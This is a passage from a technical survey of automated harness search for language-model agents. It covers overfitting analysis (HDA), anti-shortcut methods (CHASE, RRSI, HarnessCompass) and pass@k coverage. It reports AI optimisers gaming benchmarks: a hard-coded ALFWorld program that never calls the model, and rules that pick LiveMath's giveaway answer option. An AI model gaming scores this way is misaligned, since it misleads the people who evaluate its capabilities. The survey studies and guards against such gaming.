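Room for improvement also depends on the model and can disappear quickly. VISTA reports perfect scores on all 25 public games with Claude Opus 5.0.

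The games also differ from the main Terminal-Bench experiments in that each game had its own harness. Adapting to single tasks worked better on Terminal-Bench too. Without tests, harness scaling averaged 71.8% there, 4.4 points more than harness evolution and about the same as parallel sampling. Some of the success on the games may therefore come from not having to find one harness that suits every task.

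## Separating overfitting, extra computation and real improvement

A comparison at equal computation, like the one Wang and colleagues made, shows whether a search was worth running, and a held-out test shows whether its gain carries over to new tasks. Neither shows what in the new harness produced the gain. In October 2026, Ding and colleagues proposed a method for this, Harness-Delta Attribution (HDA), which splits a gain on the search set into overfitting, extra computation, and a remainder that may be real improvement.

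### Four scores and three differences

HDA compares four scores on the same tasks:

- S₁ is the score of the initial harness.
- S₂ is the score of the initial harness with as much computation per task as the evolved harness uses.
- S₃ is the score of the evolved harness, the one that the search returned.
- S₄ is the score of the evolved harness with its detected shortcuts disabled.

The three parts of the gain are differences between these scores:

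$$T = S_2 - S_1$$

$$O = S_3 - S_4$$

$$G = S_4 - S_2$$

T is the gain from extra computation without any search, O is the score the evolved harness loses without its shortcuts, and G is the remaining gain. The three add up to the total gain, S₃ − S₁.

An analysis agent measures how much computation each harness uses, usually in model calls or tokens, and proposes a way to give the initial harness the same amount, such as by running it several times and taking a vote. The agent also searches the evolved code and prompts for rules that depend on how the benchmark was built, and makes the smallest change that disables each one. A person reviews both steps.

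The table works through two cases, with each score given relative to the initial harness.

| | AHE on CREATE | Meta-Harness on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Initial harness | 0 | 0 |
| Initial harness, same computation | +5.1 points | +3 tasks |
| Evolved harness | +6.9 points | +13 tasks |
| Evolved harness, shortcuts disabled | +6.9 points | +10 tasks |
| T (extra computation) | 5.1 | 3 |
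| O (overfitting) | 0 | 3 |
| G (remainder) | 1.8 | 7 |

CREATE tests creativity by asking for many different answers to a question. Its score has no upper limit and rises with the quality and variety of the answers. AHE's search, with Claude Opus 4.8 as both proposer and target model, added an instruction to aim for at least eight answers and a rule that makes the model continue if it has given fewer than five. The average number of model calls per question rose from 1.04 to 2.46, and the score rose by 6.9 points. Running the initial harness three times on each question gained 5.1 points without any search. Ding and colleagues attribute 75% of the improvement to extra computation, which is probably a little high, because three runs at 1.04 calls each come to 3.12 calls, about a quarter more than the evolved harness made.

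The SWE-bench case used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 48 search tasks. Because successful fixes were short, the proposer added a warning for any patch that added 12 or more lines or deleted eight or more. With the warning disabled, the evolved harness solved three fewer tasks. It also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the initial harness, which solved three more tasks when given three attempts instead of two. The other seven tasks gained came from changes that should help on any repair, such as a message that tells the model when an edit command has changed nothing.

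### Results in 25 settings

The study covers Meta-Harness, AHE and *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). SkillOpt edits only one part of the harness, a single skill file. A proposer reads 40 rollouts at a time, with successes and failures in separate groups, and suggests lines to add, delete or replace. SkillOpt applies at most four of these edits per step, so that each version stays close to the last, and adopts the new file only if it scores strictly higher on a validation set. Rejected edits go into later prompts as a record of what failed. With GPT-5.5, the average score on held-out tasks from six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%, and every finished file was shorter than 2,000 tokens.

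Ding and colleagues tested 25 combinations of target model, benchmark and method, 16 of them with Meta-Harness. The tests covered four benchmarks, three methods and 11 target models, of which nine were Qwen models with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters and two were Claude models. In four combinations, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. In the other 21, overfitting explained an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. Together, they explained more than half of the gain in 14 combinations.

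Averaging the published shares by benchmark gives a very different picture for each:

| Benchmark | Settings | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated chores) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (questions on theorems) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creativity) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath account for 13 of the 21 settings. In the other eight, overfitting explains only 3% of the gain on average. The 54% figure therefore mostly reflects these two benchmarks, which have easy shortcuts, and it would be a mistake to apply it to published gains in general.

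How much of a gain comes from extra computation depends on what a method can edit. On CREATE, Meta-Harness wrote a program for Claude Haiku 4.5 that makes 20 model calls per question, and extra computation alone reproduced 49% of the program's 37.9-point gain. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the initial harness beat the evolved one when both used the same amount of computation. The published percentages are capped at 0% and 100%, so this case appears as 100% computation and the loss is not visible. SkillOpt cannot add model calls, and neither of its CREATE searches produced a significant gain.

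### A program that plays without the model

An ALFWorld task might be to heat a tomato and put it on a table. With the initial 66-line harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B solved none of the 50 search games. Meta-Harness, with Opus 4.8 as proposer, turned the harness into a 503-line program that solved all 50 and never called the model.

The program uses fixed text patterns to pick out the object, the destination and any treatment from the task description. A table lists where 47 kinds of object are likely to be. In the tomato task, the program searches places such as countertops and dining tables until it finds a tomato, then carries it to the microwave, heats it and takes it to the table. If the program starts repeating itself, another rule breaks the loop.

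HDA attributes the whole gain to overfitting. It does the same for the 2-billion-parameter model, whose harness also made no calls. The harnesses for larger models contained similar knowledge in the form of prompts, templates and rules. Across the five target models used with Meta-Harness here, HDA attributes 93% to 100% of the gain to overfitting.

A held-out test would not have revealed this. Ding and colleagues kept three of the six types of chore and every bedroom out of the search set, and the program still solved 93.3% of the 120 held-out games. They attribute this to the proposer's prior knowledge of the benchmark, which is old and widely used. The program has a recipe for cooling things in the fridge, although no game in the search set required it. The proposer could have learned this from the lists of permitted actions in the traces, but knowledge from its training seems at least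 as likely. If so, withholding tasks from the search gives little protection, because the proposer can write rules for tasks outside the search set.

The knowledge did not help every target model. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the evolved harness gained 38 points on the search games but did worse than the initial harness on the held-out games.

### An answer that is always right

LiveMath is short for *LiveMathematicianBench* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 177 multiple-choice questions, each with five options, about theorems in recent mathematics papers. To stop models from simply checking each option against the question, He, Yu and colleagues replaced the correct option in some questions with a statement that one of the others is correct "but a stronger result can be proven". That other option is true but weaker than the theorem. To answer properly, a model has to recognise the weaker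 result and also work out that more can be proved.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.4% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 17.6% of the altered ones, which is worse than guessing.

The new option appears only in questions where it is the right answer, so anyone who has seen a few solutions can pick it without reading the mathematics. It appears in 21 of the 35 search questions that Ding and colleagues used, and all three methods found this shortcut. Meta-Harness wrote code that checks for the option's wording and returns that option without first calling the model. SkillOpt told the model to treat the option as its default. AHE added a rule about it to the system prompt, and HDA attributes all of the resulting 48.6-point gain to overfitting, even though the target model was Opus 4.8.

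The option also appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions. Meta-Harness's program for the 0.8-billion-parameter model answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71. Its overall score was 60%, well above the 43.5% that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the benchmark's original test, scored there. The held-out average alone would suggest that a tiny model can do research-level mathematics.

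The same rule probably explains much of a gain published by Yang and colleagues. In their experiments, SkillOpt raised GPT-5.5's score on LiveMath from 37.6% to 66.9% with a single accepted edit. They cite a rule from the finished skill, to "prefer a justified stronger-result option over true but weaker corollaries", and describe such rules as transferable procedural knowledge. GPT-5.4 answered about 30% of the altered questions correctly in the original test. If GPT-5.5 started from a similar level, getting all 53 right would add 30 points, about as much as the whole gain.

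Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, found the shortcut again with a fourth method, Trace2Skill, and their results show that it can do harm. They tested a skill of 2,603 words with Qwen3.5-9B:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 53 questions with the option | 11.2% | 71.5% |
| 71 other questions | 52.7% | 43.7% |
| All 124 questions | about 35% | about 56% |

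The average rose by about 21 points, but the model got worse at the questions that still required mathematics. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, the same skill raised the score on the first group by 6.6 points and lowered it on the second by 4.9, so the average barely changed.

### What counts as a better harness

The ALFWorld program is an excellent harness for ALFWorld if judged by average reward alone. It solves nearly every game and costs almost nothing to run.

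Bypassing the model is not a fault in itself, although Ding and colleagues list the removal of model calls among their examples of shortcuts. For example, a harness can use a calculator for arithmetic, and this will work for any numbers. The ALFWorld program, however, can handle only the objects and phrasings covered by its lists and patterns. Its score is good evidence about ALFWorld games, but almost no evidence about other household tasks or what the 0.8-billion-parameter model can do.

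The LiveMath rule is worse because it is useless even for real mathematical questions, which don't come with an option that gives away the answer. It lets the harness get the reward without doing the task that the reward is supposed to measure.

Anyone who claims that one harness is better than another should therefore say which tasks it is better for. A harness is better for those tasks if it scores higher with the same amount of computation and keeps its advantage when the benchmark is built differently but the goal stays the same. By this standard, the ALFWorld program is better for ALFWorld but has not been shown to be better on other tasks, and the LiveMath rule is not an improvement.

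### Why validation tasks did not solve the problem

Ding and colleagues added a validation set to their 16 Meta-Harness searches to see whether it would prevent overfitting. The proposer could see each harness's average validation score, but not the individual results or traces. They then ran two harnesses from each search on the held-out set, the one with the best search score and the one with the best validation score.

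The harness with the best validation score did better in 10 settings and worse in 6. On average, choosing by validation score added 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.8 on LiveMath, and it lowered the score on CREATE by 0.4.

The LiveMath validation questions also contain the giveaway option, so a harness that exploits it scores well on them too. SkillOpt's rule passed a strict validation test for the same reason. Validation helped more on ALFWorld, where the validation games included all six types of chore and so favoured harnesses that could handle more than the three types in the search set.

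The validation sets were also small, with 18 questions for LiveMath and 24 tasks for SWE-bench, so one lucky success could decide which harness won.

Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) had more success with validation in *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills*. They ran a skill optimiser for up to ten rounds on five benchmarks with three models. Based on validation scores, they chose a revised skill in 11 of the 14 settings, and nine of those skills improved the held-out score. LiveMath was again a problem. The skill chosen for GPT-5.5 gained 5.7 points on the validation questions, or only two questions out of 35, and lost 6.6 points on the held-out ones.

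### How far to trust the three shares

Ding and colleagues call O a lower bound on overfitting, because an audit can miss shortcuts and some are too entangled with useful code to disable. Any overfitting left out of O is counted in G, which they call an upper bound on generalisable improvement. Both bounds depend on the audit never classing a useful rule as a shortcut, and telling the two apart is a matter of judgement.

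The patch-size warning on SWE-bench, for example, gives sound advice, since human reviewers also ask for small fixes, but its limits of 12 and eight lines came from the search tasks and could spoil a repair that needs more. Another example is the prompt that AHE generated for LiveMath, which includes an instruction to choose the special option if a stronger true statement exists. That is what the option means, so a reviewer could reasonably call the instruction an explanation of the question format, but HDA counted the entire gain as overfitting.

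SkillOpt's work on spreadsheets raises the same difficulty, though less blatantly than the LiveMath option. One of its rules is to write calculated values into the cells, even if the task mentions formulas, because the grader reads only values. But an office worker who asks for a formula usually wants the result to update when the data change.

Extra computation doesn't explain all of the gains on SpreadsheetBench. In Liu and colleagues' tests, an evolved skill raised GPT-5.5's score from 50.2% to 85.8%. They also gave the initial skill several attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded, but it still scored 31 points below the evolved skill. On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, the same control came within half a point of the evolved skill. HDA would assign most of the spreadsheet gain to O or G, and the split would depend on how the auditor judged rules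 like the one about formulas.

HDA has no separate term for luck. It first uses repeated random samples of the tasks to check that the gain on the search set is statistically significant, but this test does not correct for the bias from picking the best of many candidates. Any luck that helped the winning candidate therefore counts as real improvement unless the audit or the extra computation accounts for it.

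A high G can be misleading, as it was in two settings on SWE-bench Verified. Out of 48 tasks, Meta-Harness raised the number solved by four with Qwen3.6-27B and by six with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The audit found no shortcuts and the harnesses used no extra computation, so G was 100% in both settings. But both evolved harnesses did worse than the initial one on the held-out tasks. A high G means only that the analysis found no other explanation for the gain, so it can't replace a held-out test.

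G can also be too low. In the CREATE comparison, the initial harness had slightly more computation than the evolved one, which raised T and lowered G. On SWE-bench, a task counted as solved for the control if any of several attempts passed the hidden tests, which overstates the benefit of extra computation.

A gain that remains after accounting for overfitting and extra computation may still come from better-formatted answers rather than a more capable agent. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, an 18-word instruction raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by 66.2 points. Without the instruction, 96.1% of the responses contained a correct answer, but the scorer rejected most of them because they were full sentences. When the harness enforced short answers and returned errors to the model, the instruction added only 2.2 points.

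HDA keeps the target model fixed, so it also cannot detect a harness that suits only one model. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a skill that SkillOpt had optimised for Qwen3.5-9B. On questions that come with Wikipedia passages, the score fell from 62.0% to 13.6%. About three quarters of the responses still contained a correct answer, but the skill made the model fill the answer field with a worksheet of extracted facts. SkillOpt's own transfer tests had all found gains, but the tests between models covered only GPT models from a single generation.

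The choice of models and benchmarks may make overfitting look more common than it is elsewhere. In 18 of the 21 settings with a significant gain, the target was a Qwen model with at most 35 billion parameters. If a model solves no tasks, hard-coded rules may be the only way to raise the score, and a strong proposer can write them most easily for a benchmark that appeared in its training data. But LiveMath weakens this explanation, because it dates only from April 2026 and a search with Opus 4.8 as the target still exploited its shortcut. The cause there was a flaw in the questions. A direct check is to change the benchmark's protocol and run the finished harness again.

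## Shortcuts shared by a whole benchmark, and methods meant to prevent them

In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make this check part of the search. Their method, CHASE, changes the benchmark's protocol while the optimiser is running and rejects harnesses whose gains depend too much on the original protocol. Two other methods, RRSI and HarnessCompass, restrict what the optimiser may add.

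### Two kinds of shortcut

A task-specific shortcut helps with only one task. For example, a harness might recognise the wording of a question and open the document that contains the answer. This raises the score on the search set but not on new tasks, so a held-out test exposes it.

A benchmark-wide shortcut relies on something that all the tasks share, such as the folder where the evidence usually is. Because the held-out tasks share it too, scores rise on both the tuning tasks and the held-out tasks, and the held-out test doesn't detect the shortcut. Ding and colleagues found that all three of their optimisers exploited one such shortcut, the LiveMath option that gave away its own answer.

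Zhu and colleagues look for a less obvious case in OfficeQA Full, a set of 246 questions about 697 US Treasury Bulletin documents. Tables in these documents may give amounts in thousands or in millions, and 58.1% of the questions mention such a scale. A table begins on the next nonblank line after 95.2% of the lines that state a unit. A proposer could therefore write a rule that looks for the unit just above the table, and the rule would work on held-out questions because they use the same documents. But it would be less reliable than one might infer from the 95.2%, because only 67.6% of the tables have a unit line directly above them.

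### Where adaptation ends

A harness is supposed to adapt to its documents and tools, so not every rule that suits a benchmark is a shortcut. For Zhu and colleagues, a gain is legitimate if it relies on information needed to solve the task, such as the contents of the documents or what the tools do. It is a shortcut if it relies on a feature that the task does not require but that happens to accompany the right evidence in this release of the benchmark. In a multiple-choice test, writing the answer in a form the scorer can read is adaptation, while choosing option C because it is often correct is a shortcut.

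The unit line is harder to classify. An instruction to keep a unit with every number is clearly adaptation. Zhu and colleagues class a rule that finds the unit by its position as a shortcut, because the position is a convention of the text version of the documents. But people reading a printed table use the same convention, and all 697 documents, from 1939 to 2025, contain examples of it. The rule would help an agent answer questions about the next Treasury Bulletin, but might fail if the agent is meant for financial documents in general.

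The paper allows for this by letting a benchmark's specification list the features that will always be present in real use. That is sensible, but it means nobody can classify a rule just by reading the harness, because they also have to decide what the harness is for.

### How CHASE works

CHASE uses two coding agents. The proposer edits the harness, and a second agent, the challenger, edits the protocol. Each round on OfficeQA has four steps:

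1. The proposer writes three new harnesses. CHASE discards any harness that loses more than 5 points of its gain under a protocol change already in its archive. From the rest, including the current and initial harnesses, it picks the one with the best score on the original benchmark.
2. The challenger reads the chosen harness and its traces, then proposes eight protocol changes that might make the gain disappear. Each comes with a precise specification that a program can carry out.
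3. Automatic checks reject any change that alters the tasks. Two of the remaining changes run on a separate set of questions, and the more damaging one goes forward.
4. That change runs on a set of fresh questions. If the harness loses at least 7.5 points of its gain there too, the change joins the archive and constrains every later round.

A change has to pass seven checks. Together, they require the questions, answers, document contents, available tools, resource limits and scoring to stay the same. The change must also apply one rule to every question, give the same result each time, and be reversible where it alters something.

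Let S be the score on the original benchmark and S_b the score after protocol change b. H₀ is the initial harness, as before, and H is the optimised one. The lost gain is

$$\Delta_b = [S(H) - S(H_0)] - [S_b(H) - S_b(H_0)]$$

The first bracket is the gain on the original benchmark, and the second is the gain after the change. The formula compares gains instead of scores because a protocol change can make a benchmark harder for any harness. If both harnesses drop by 10 points, the lost gain is zero. A negative value means the gain grew.

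In the first OfficeQA round, the challenger's hypothesis was that the new harness relied on the usual positions of units and notes, so it proposed collecting them above each table. Instead, the program that ran moved the text of each search result into a different field, labelled "before", and kept the text in its original order. The new harness had scored 8.2 points above the initial harness on the search questions, but after this change it scored 5.1 points below it.

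This shows that the gain depended on the format of the search results, but it is not evidence that the harness had learned where to find units, an explanation Zhu and colleagues call a conjecture. When they later moved the units and notes as well, the harness's score did not change. Even this test is weak evidence about the unit rule, because most units were already above their tables.

The later rounds reveal a weakness in the acceptance rule:

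| Harness | Gain, original format | Gain, changed format | Lost gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 8.2 | −5.1 | 13.3 | Dropped |
| Round 2, best in the changed format | 15.3 | 9.2 | 6.1 | Rejected |
| Round 3, final | 4.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | Accepted |

The round 2 harness had a larger gain than the final one in both formats. CHASE rejected it because its rule limits how much gain a harness may lose, regardless of how much remains. With 49 questions and two rollouts each, the harness exceeded the limit by the equivalent of two rollouts. Choosing the harness with the best score in its worst format would have kept it.

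On 76 held-out OfficeQA questions in the original format, the final harness scored 68.9% and the initial one 68.0%. In the changed format, the final harness scored 68.0% and the initial one 64.5%. Both differences could be due to chance, so there was hardly any gain for CHASE to preserve.

### What the theorem guarantees

Zhu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gain lost on an ideal version of the benchmark that has no shortcuts. They assume that applying some of the archived changes in sequence would produce this version. With high probability, the lost gain is then at most the number of changes in the sequence times the sum of the largest lost gain measured on the final test set and a margin for sampling error. The bound also includes an allowance for changes that do more damage together than separately.

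The proof assumes that the test tasks are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the harness and the archive were final before anyone opened the test set. A careful experimenter can ensure the second condition. The assumption that the archive covers every shortcut is much harder to satisfy, because nobody knows all the shortcuts in a real benchmark.

The margin for error is also far too wide to be useful at the sizes tested. For an archive containing the original protocol and one change, at 95% confidence, the formula gives a margin of 68 points with 76 questions and more than 100 points with 21 tasks. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 14,000 tasks. The theorem helps explain why the method could work, but evidence that it works has to come from the experiments.

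Another of their theorems applies when the challenger's change fails confirmation in a round. It implies that no other valid change would do much more damage, up to sampling error, but only if the challenger has found the most damaging change on its own question set. In practice, the challenger proposes eight changes and CHASE runs two of them.

### Tests with known and unknown shortcuts

Zhu and colleagues built Syn-Ledger, a synthetic benchmark, so that they would know the shortcuts in advance. Each task has twelve ledger documents, two of which contain the figures needed for a calculation. In the ordinary version, those two tend to have shorter file names, sit in shallower folders and come earlier in the search results, among other clues. In the neutral version, none of these features is related to which documents contain the figures.

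The table gives scores on 208 held-out tasks. HarnessEvolve is an optimiser that compares failed attempts with verified solutions. The direct-access row gives results for an optimiser that could use the score on the neutral version to choose its harness.

| Optimiser | With shortcuts | Shortcuts removed |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial harness) | 81.89% | 15.22% |
| HarnessCompass | 80.45% | 14.74% |
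| Meta-Harness | 82.05% | 19.87% |
| HarnessEvolve | 93.59% | 18.27% |
| Direct access | 83.01% | 32.69% |
| CHASE | 87.18% | 38.30% |

HarnessEvolve has the best score with the shortcuts in place, but when they are removed, its gain falls from 11.7 points to 3.0, while CHASE's rises from 5.3 to 23.1. CHASE's 20-point lead over HarnessEvolve without the shortcuts is too large to come from the choice of test tasks.

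The setting is extreme, however. Even the initial harness loses 67 points when the shortcuts disappear, probably because the agent can open documents only six times per task and so depends heavily on finding the right ones early. CHASE also beat the optimiser with direct access by 5.6 points, even though that optimiser could select for exactly what the test measures. Each method apparently had only one search, so some of these differences may be due to luck.

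The test on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of difficult software repairs, is more realistic but much smaller. The target model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The archived change put tags around the issue description and reversed the order of the fields in each tool result. HarnessEvolve's gain fell from 8.57 to 3.81 points, and CHASE's from 11.43 to 10.48.

These figures come from 21 tasks with five attempts each, so HarnessEvolve lost the equivalent of five successes and CHASE lost one. The difference between the two methods' scores could be due to chance. CHASE also had an advantage because it had used this protocol change to choose its harness and HarnessEvolve had not.

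The search results show how noisy such small sets are. The change seemed to increase the gain of CHASE's second-round harness by 16 points on one set of ten tasks, but to reduce it by 16 points on the ten confirmation tasks. Because of that reduction, the change entered the archive.

A fairer test uses a change that is new to CHASE. Zhu and colleagues made one for OfficeQA by reversing the order of table columns, keeping each heading with its column. The initial and final harnesses both scored 67.1% on this version. The small gain on the original format disappeared, although the loss of 0.9 points was within CHASE's limit.

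### RRSI: restricting how the search moves

In machine learning, regularisation means restricting a model so that it fits less of the noise in its training data. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, apply the idea to harness search. The name stands for "regularized recursive self-improvement". The proposer may still edit any part of the harness, but the search follows stricter rules:

- **Edit budget.** A candidate may combine up to three or four separate edits at the start of the search and only one at the end. With fewer edits in a candidate, it is easier to tell which of them changed the score.
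- **Screening.** A critic, which is another model, reads the changed code before any rollouts and rejects task names, answers and other logic specific to the benchmark. A rejected candidate never gets a score that might tempt later rounds to copy it.
- **Noise limit.** Repeated runs of the initial harness show how much scores vary by chance. A candidate may not fall below the best score so far by more than this amount, and a gain smaller than this cannot justify much extra cost.
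- **Pruning.** If recent edits to a component have brought no gain for several rounds, the proposer receives an instruction to remove what is not working.

A candidate with a gain above the noise limit must also satisfy a cost rule:

$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta S$$

ΔS is the gain in score, and ΔC is the relative increase in tokens per attempt. The constants β₀ and β₁ set how many extra tokens a gain can justify. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 178 rollouts per evaluation, the rule allows 10% more tokens plus another 25% for each additional success. A candidate with seven more successes, a gain of 3.9 points, could therefore use up to 185% more tokens, which is a generous limit. The search accepted one such candidate that used 130% more.

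In the most informative experiment, Xia and colleagues searched for harnesses using 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They then ran each final harness on 40 held-out legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work: JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents. Claude Opus 4.8 was the target model throughout. TTHE is a method for revising a harness while it is in use.

| Optimiser | Search tasks | Held-out legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
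|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial harness) | 89.4% | 86.9% | 39.7% |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0% | 89.2% | 40.6% |
| HarnessX | 91.8% | 89.1% | 39.7% |
| TTHE | 91.1% | 88.5% | 38.0% |
| AHE | 90.7% | 88.7% | 39.2% |
| RRSI | 90.5% | 89.2% | 43.6% |

The methods differ little on the held-out legal tasks, where Meta-Harness and RRSI tie. On the other benchmarks, RRSI gains 3.9 points and Meta-Harness gains 0.9. This is consistent with the optimisers other than RRSI having learned things that are useful only within Harvey LAB.

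Their final harnesses support this reading. Meta-Harness wrote a 730-word work method that opens by telling the model that its document will be graded against a strict item-by-item rubric. TTHE accumulated about 8,500 words of instructions, of which roughly 1,000 apply only to documents with tracked changes. RRSI accepted only four edits in 20 rounds. One makes the model check its coverage before finishing, and the other three add checks that read the finished file and report problems, such as a figure from the sources that is missing from it.

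Removing all the restrictions produced the same pattern. The search score rose to 92.8%, and the average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3%. Restoring only the limits on proposals raised that average to 41.0%, and restoring only the acceptance rules raised it to 41.9%. Xia and colleagues also repeated the full RRSI search from the start, and the second harness averaged 43.7%, so the result does not depend on one lucky search.

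The benefit of screening is less clear. In the Terminal-Bench search, the critic reviewed 38 candidates and rejected only one outright, because it was labelled with the wrong component. The critic may still make the proposer less likely to write shortcuts, but the published ablations do not test the critic separately.

The headline gains of 14.1 and 4.7 points come from different searches. The 14.1-point gain is on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, measured on the same 89 tasks used in the search. The same harness gained 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. With Opus 4.8, the gains on these two benchmarks were 6.0 and 1.8 points. The 4.7-point gain is on JobBench and is the largest on any of the five benchmarks not used in the searches. Language models grade JobBench, so a harness could gain points there by matching the grading models' preferences. But RRSI also gained 4.3 points on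 Frontier-Eng, where simulators and other fixed programs grade engineering designs.

Extra computation may explain part of the gain. On the legal tasks, RRSI's harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.56 million for the initial harness and 3.80 million for unrestricted search. Xia and colleagues accept that some of the improvement comes from the extra tokens, but they did not give the initial harness the same number.

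At least one other system has adopted the same kind of edit budget and critic. It is a platform for finding signs of disease in blood and other fluids, described in *BioMed Harness* (2026).

### HarnessCompass: admitting only general rules

*HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mainly restricts what an edit may contain. Its ban on task-specific edits seems to account for much of its held-out gain on SWE-bench Verified. It also instructs the proposer to give each lesson a condition that an agent can check on an unfamiliar task.

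For example, the instructions forbid a rule that tells the agent to make one format branch handle a second format. An acceptable version tells the agent to correct a shared function if it passes a wrong value to several places, but to keep the fix local if the value is wrong in only one place.

A second requirement is that new code must do something, such as run a test or install a missing package, and that advice must go in the prompt or memory. Zhang and colleagues reason that code which only inserts advice relies on a guess about when the advice applies. During the C++ search, the search score rose when the optimiser added the function that inserted a reminder to run the tests, but this requirement would forbid that function.

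HarnessCompass develops code and guidance in two separate harnesses each round, then merges useful edits from the weaker one into the stronger. If the stronger one beat the current harness, it accepts the merged harness without testing it first. As with Self-Harness, it could therefore accept a bad combination of edits.

The finished harness also seems to help a second model. Zhang and colleagues developed it with GPT-5.4 and ran it unchanged with Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.0% to 73.8%, including the 50 search tasks. On the 450 held-out tasks, the score rose from 70.2% to 73.6%, or about 15 more tasks solved. If two runs disagree on 20% of the tasks, as assumed earlier, the standard error of the gain is about 2 points with one attempt per task, so this gain could still be due to chance.

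Banning shortcuts does not by itself produce a better harness. Zhu and colleagues' implementation of HarnessCompass scored 64.0% on the held-out OfficeQA questions, 4 points below the initial harness. On Syn-Ledger, they told HarnessCompass's rule checker to reject rules based on file names, folder depth or search position, but the resulting harness still did no better than the initial one in either version.

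### What each method catches, costs and misses

| Method | What it catches | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | Gains that depend on file names, layout or the format of results | 2.4 times as many search tokens as HarnessCompass on OfficeQA, and some good harnesses | Shortcuts in the questions or the scoring, and protocol changes that the challenger never proposes |
| RRSI | Lucky, expensive or useless additions, and edits that name tasks or answers | Smaller gains on the search tasks, and a harness that still uses more tokens than the initial one | Cheap rules that sound general but suit only one benchmark |
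| HarnessCompass | Rules tied to one task, test or project | Two new harnesses to test in every round, and useful reminders that the placement rule forbids | General-sounding rules that rely on the protocol |

The LiveMath shortcut would be difficult for all three methods to prevent. CHASE has to leave the questions unchanged, so it could not reword the option that gives away the answer. A rule to prefer that option could pass HarnessCompass's ban because it mentions no particular question. RRSI's critic would have to recognise the rule as specific to the benchmark. None of the three methods is designed to stop a harness from deliberately interfering with its own scoring.

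A different set of mathematics questions would expose the LiveMath rule immediately. The simplest protection is therefore to test the finished harness on another benchmark of similar tasks, as Xia and colleagues did. An optimiser can also use several benchmarks during the search. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes a method that draws every training batch from five benchmarks in different fields, so a rule that exploits one must also avoid harming performance on the other four.

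## More reliable success or a wider range of solvable tasks

When a gain holds up on new tasks and against equal computation, the target model may be succeeding more often on tasks it could already solve some of the time, which researchers call elicitation. Or it may be solving tasks it never solved before, which they call expansion. Pass@1 rises in both cases. The difference matters most when a further search or training run uses the successful attempts, because it can build on even one success on a previously unsolved task.

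### Measuring coverage

The usual test is to attempt each task many times and compare pass@k at large k, also known as coverage. If c of a task's n rollouts succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose k rollouts that all fail, and the denominator counts all the ways to choose k rollouts. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used this estimator because the simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ is biased. With two successes in four rollouts, for example, the simpler formula gives a pass@2 of 75% instead of 83%.

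In this invented example, pass@1 rises while coverage falls:

| Successes in eight rollouts | Initial harness | Optimised harness |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Task 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Task 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Task 4 | 1 | 0 |
| pass@1 | 25% | 43.8% |
| pass@2 | 43.8% | 49.1% |
| pass@4 | 69.3% | 50% |
| pass@8 | 100% | 50% |

The optimised harness is better for a user who gets one attempt, but the initial harness is better for a user who can make four attempts and recognise a correct one.

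This pattern first drew attention in reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training raised pass@1, but that the untrained models overtook the trained ones as k grew. On one maths benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern does not always hold. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training on maths raised a Qwen model's coverage of a 30-question competition from 23 to 25 questions and lowered a Gemma model's from 20 to 18.

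### A better harness or a stronger model

In *Elicitation or Expansion?* (October 2026), Kim, Seo and colleagues applied the same test to harnesses. They ran Meta-Harness for 20 iterations with Claude Opus 5 as the proposer, then compared three systems on held-out tasks: the target model in its initial harness, the target model in the optimised harness, and a stronger reference model in the initial harness. The reference was either a larger model from the same family or the target model at a higher reasoning effort.

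They also loosened the scoring so that better formatting would not look like greater ability. Under the original exact-match rule for HotpotQA, "Marcy Playground was formed first" counts as wrong when the expected answer is "Marcy Playground". Under this rule, Qwen3-32B scored lower than Qwen3-8B.

On text classification, the target model was GPT-OSS-20B and the reference was GPT-OSS-120B:

| Dataset | pass@1, 20B (initial → optimised) | pass@1, 120B | pass@64, 20B (initial → optimised) | pass@64, 120B |
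|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 82.08% → 84.66% | 85.08% | 95.75% → 94.81% | 95.75% |
| LawBench (criminal charges) | 18.86% → 44.00% | 27.95% | 53% → 56% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 6.25% → 9.64% | 16.94% | 28% → 32% | 35% |

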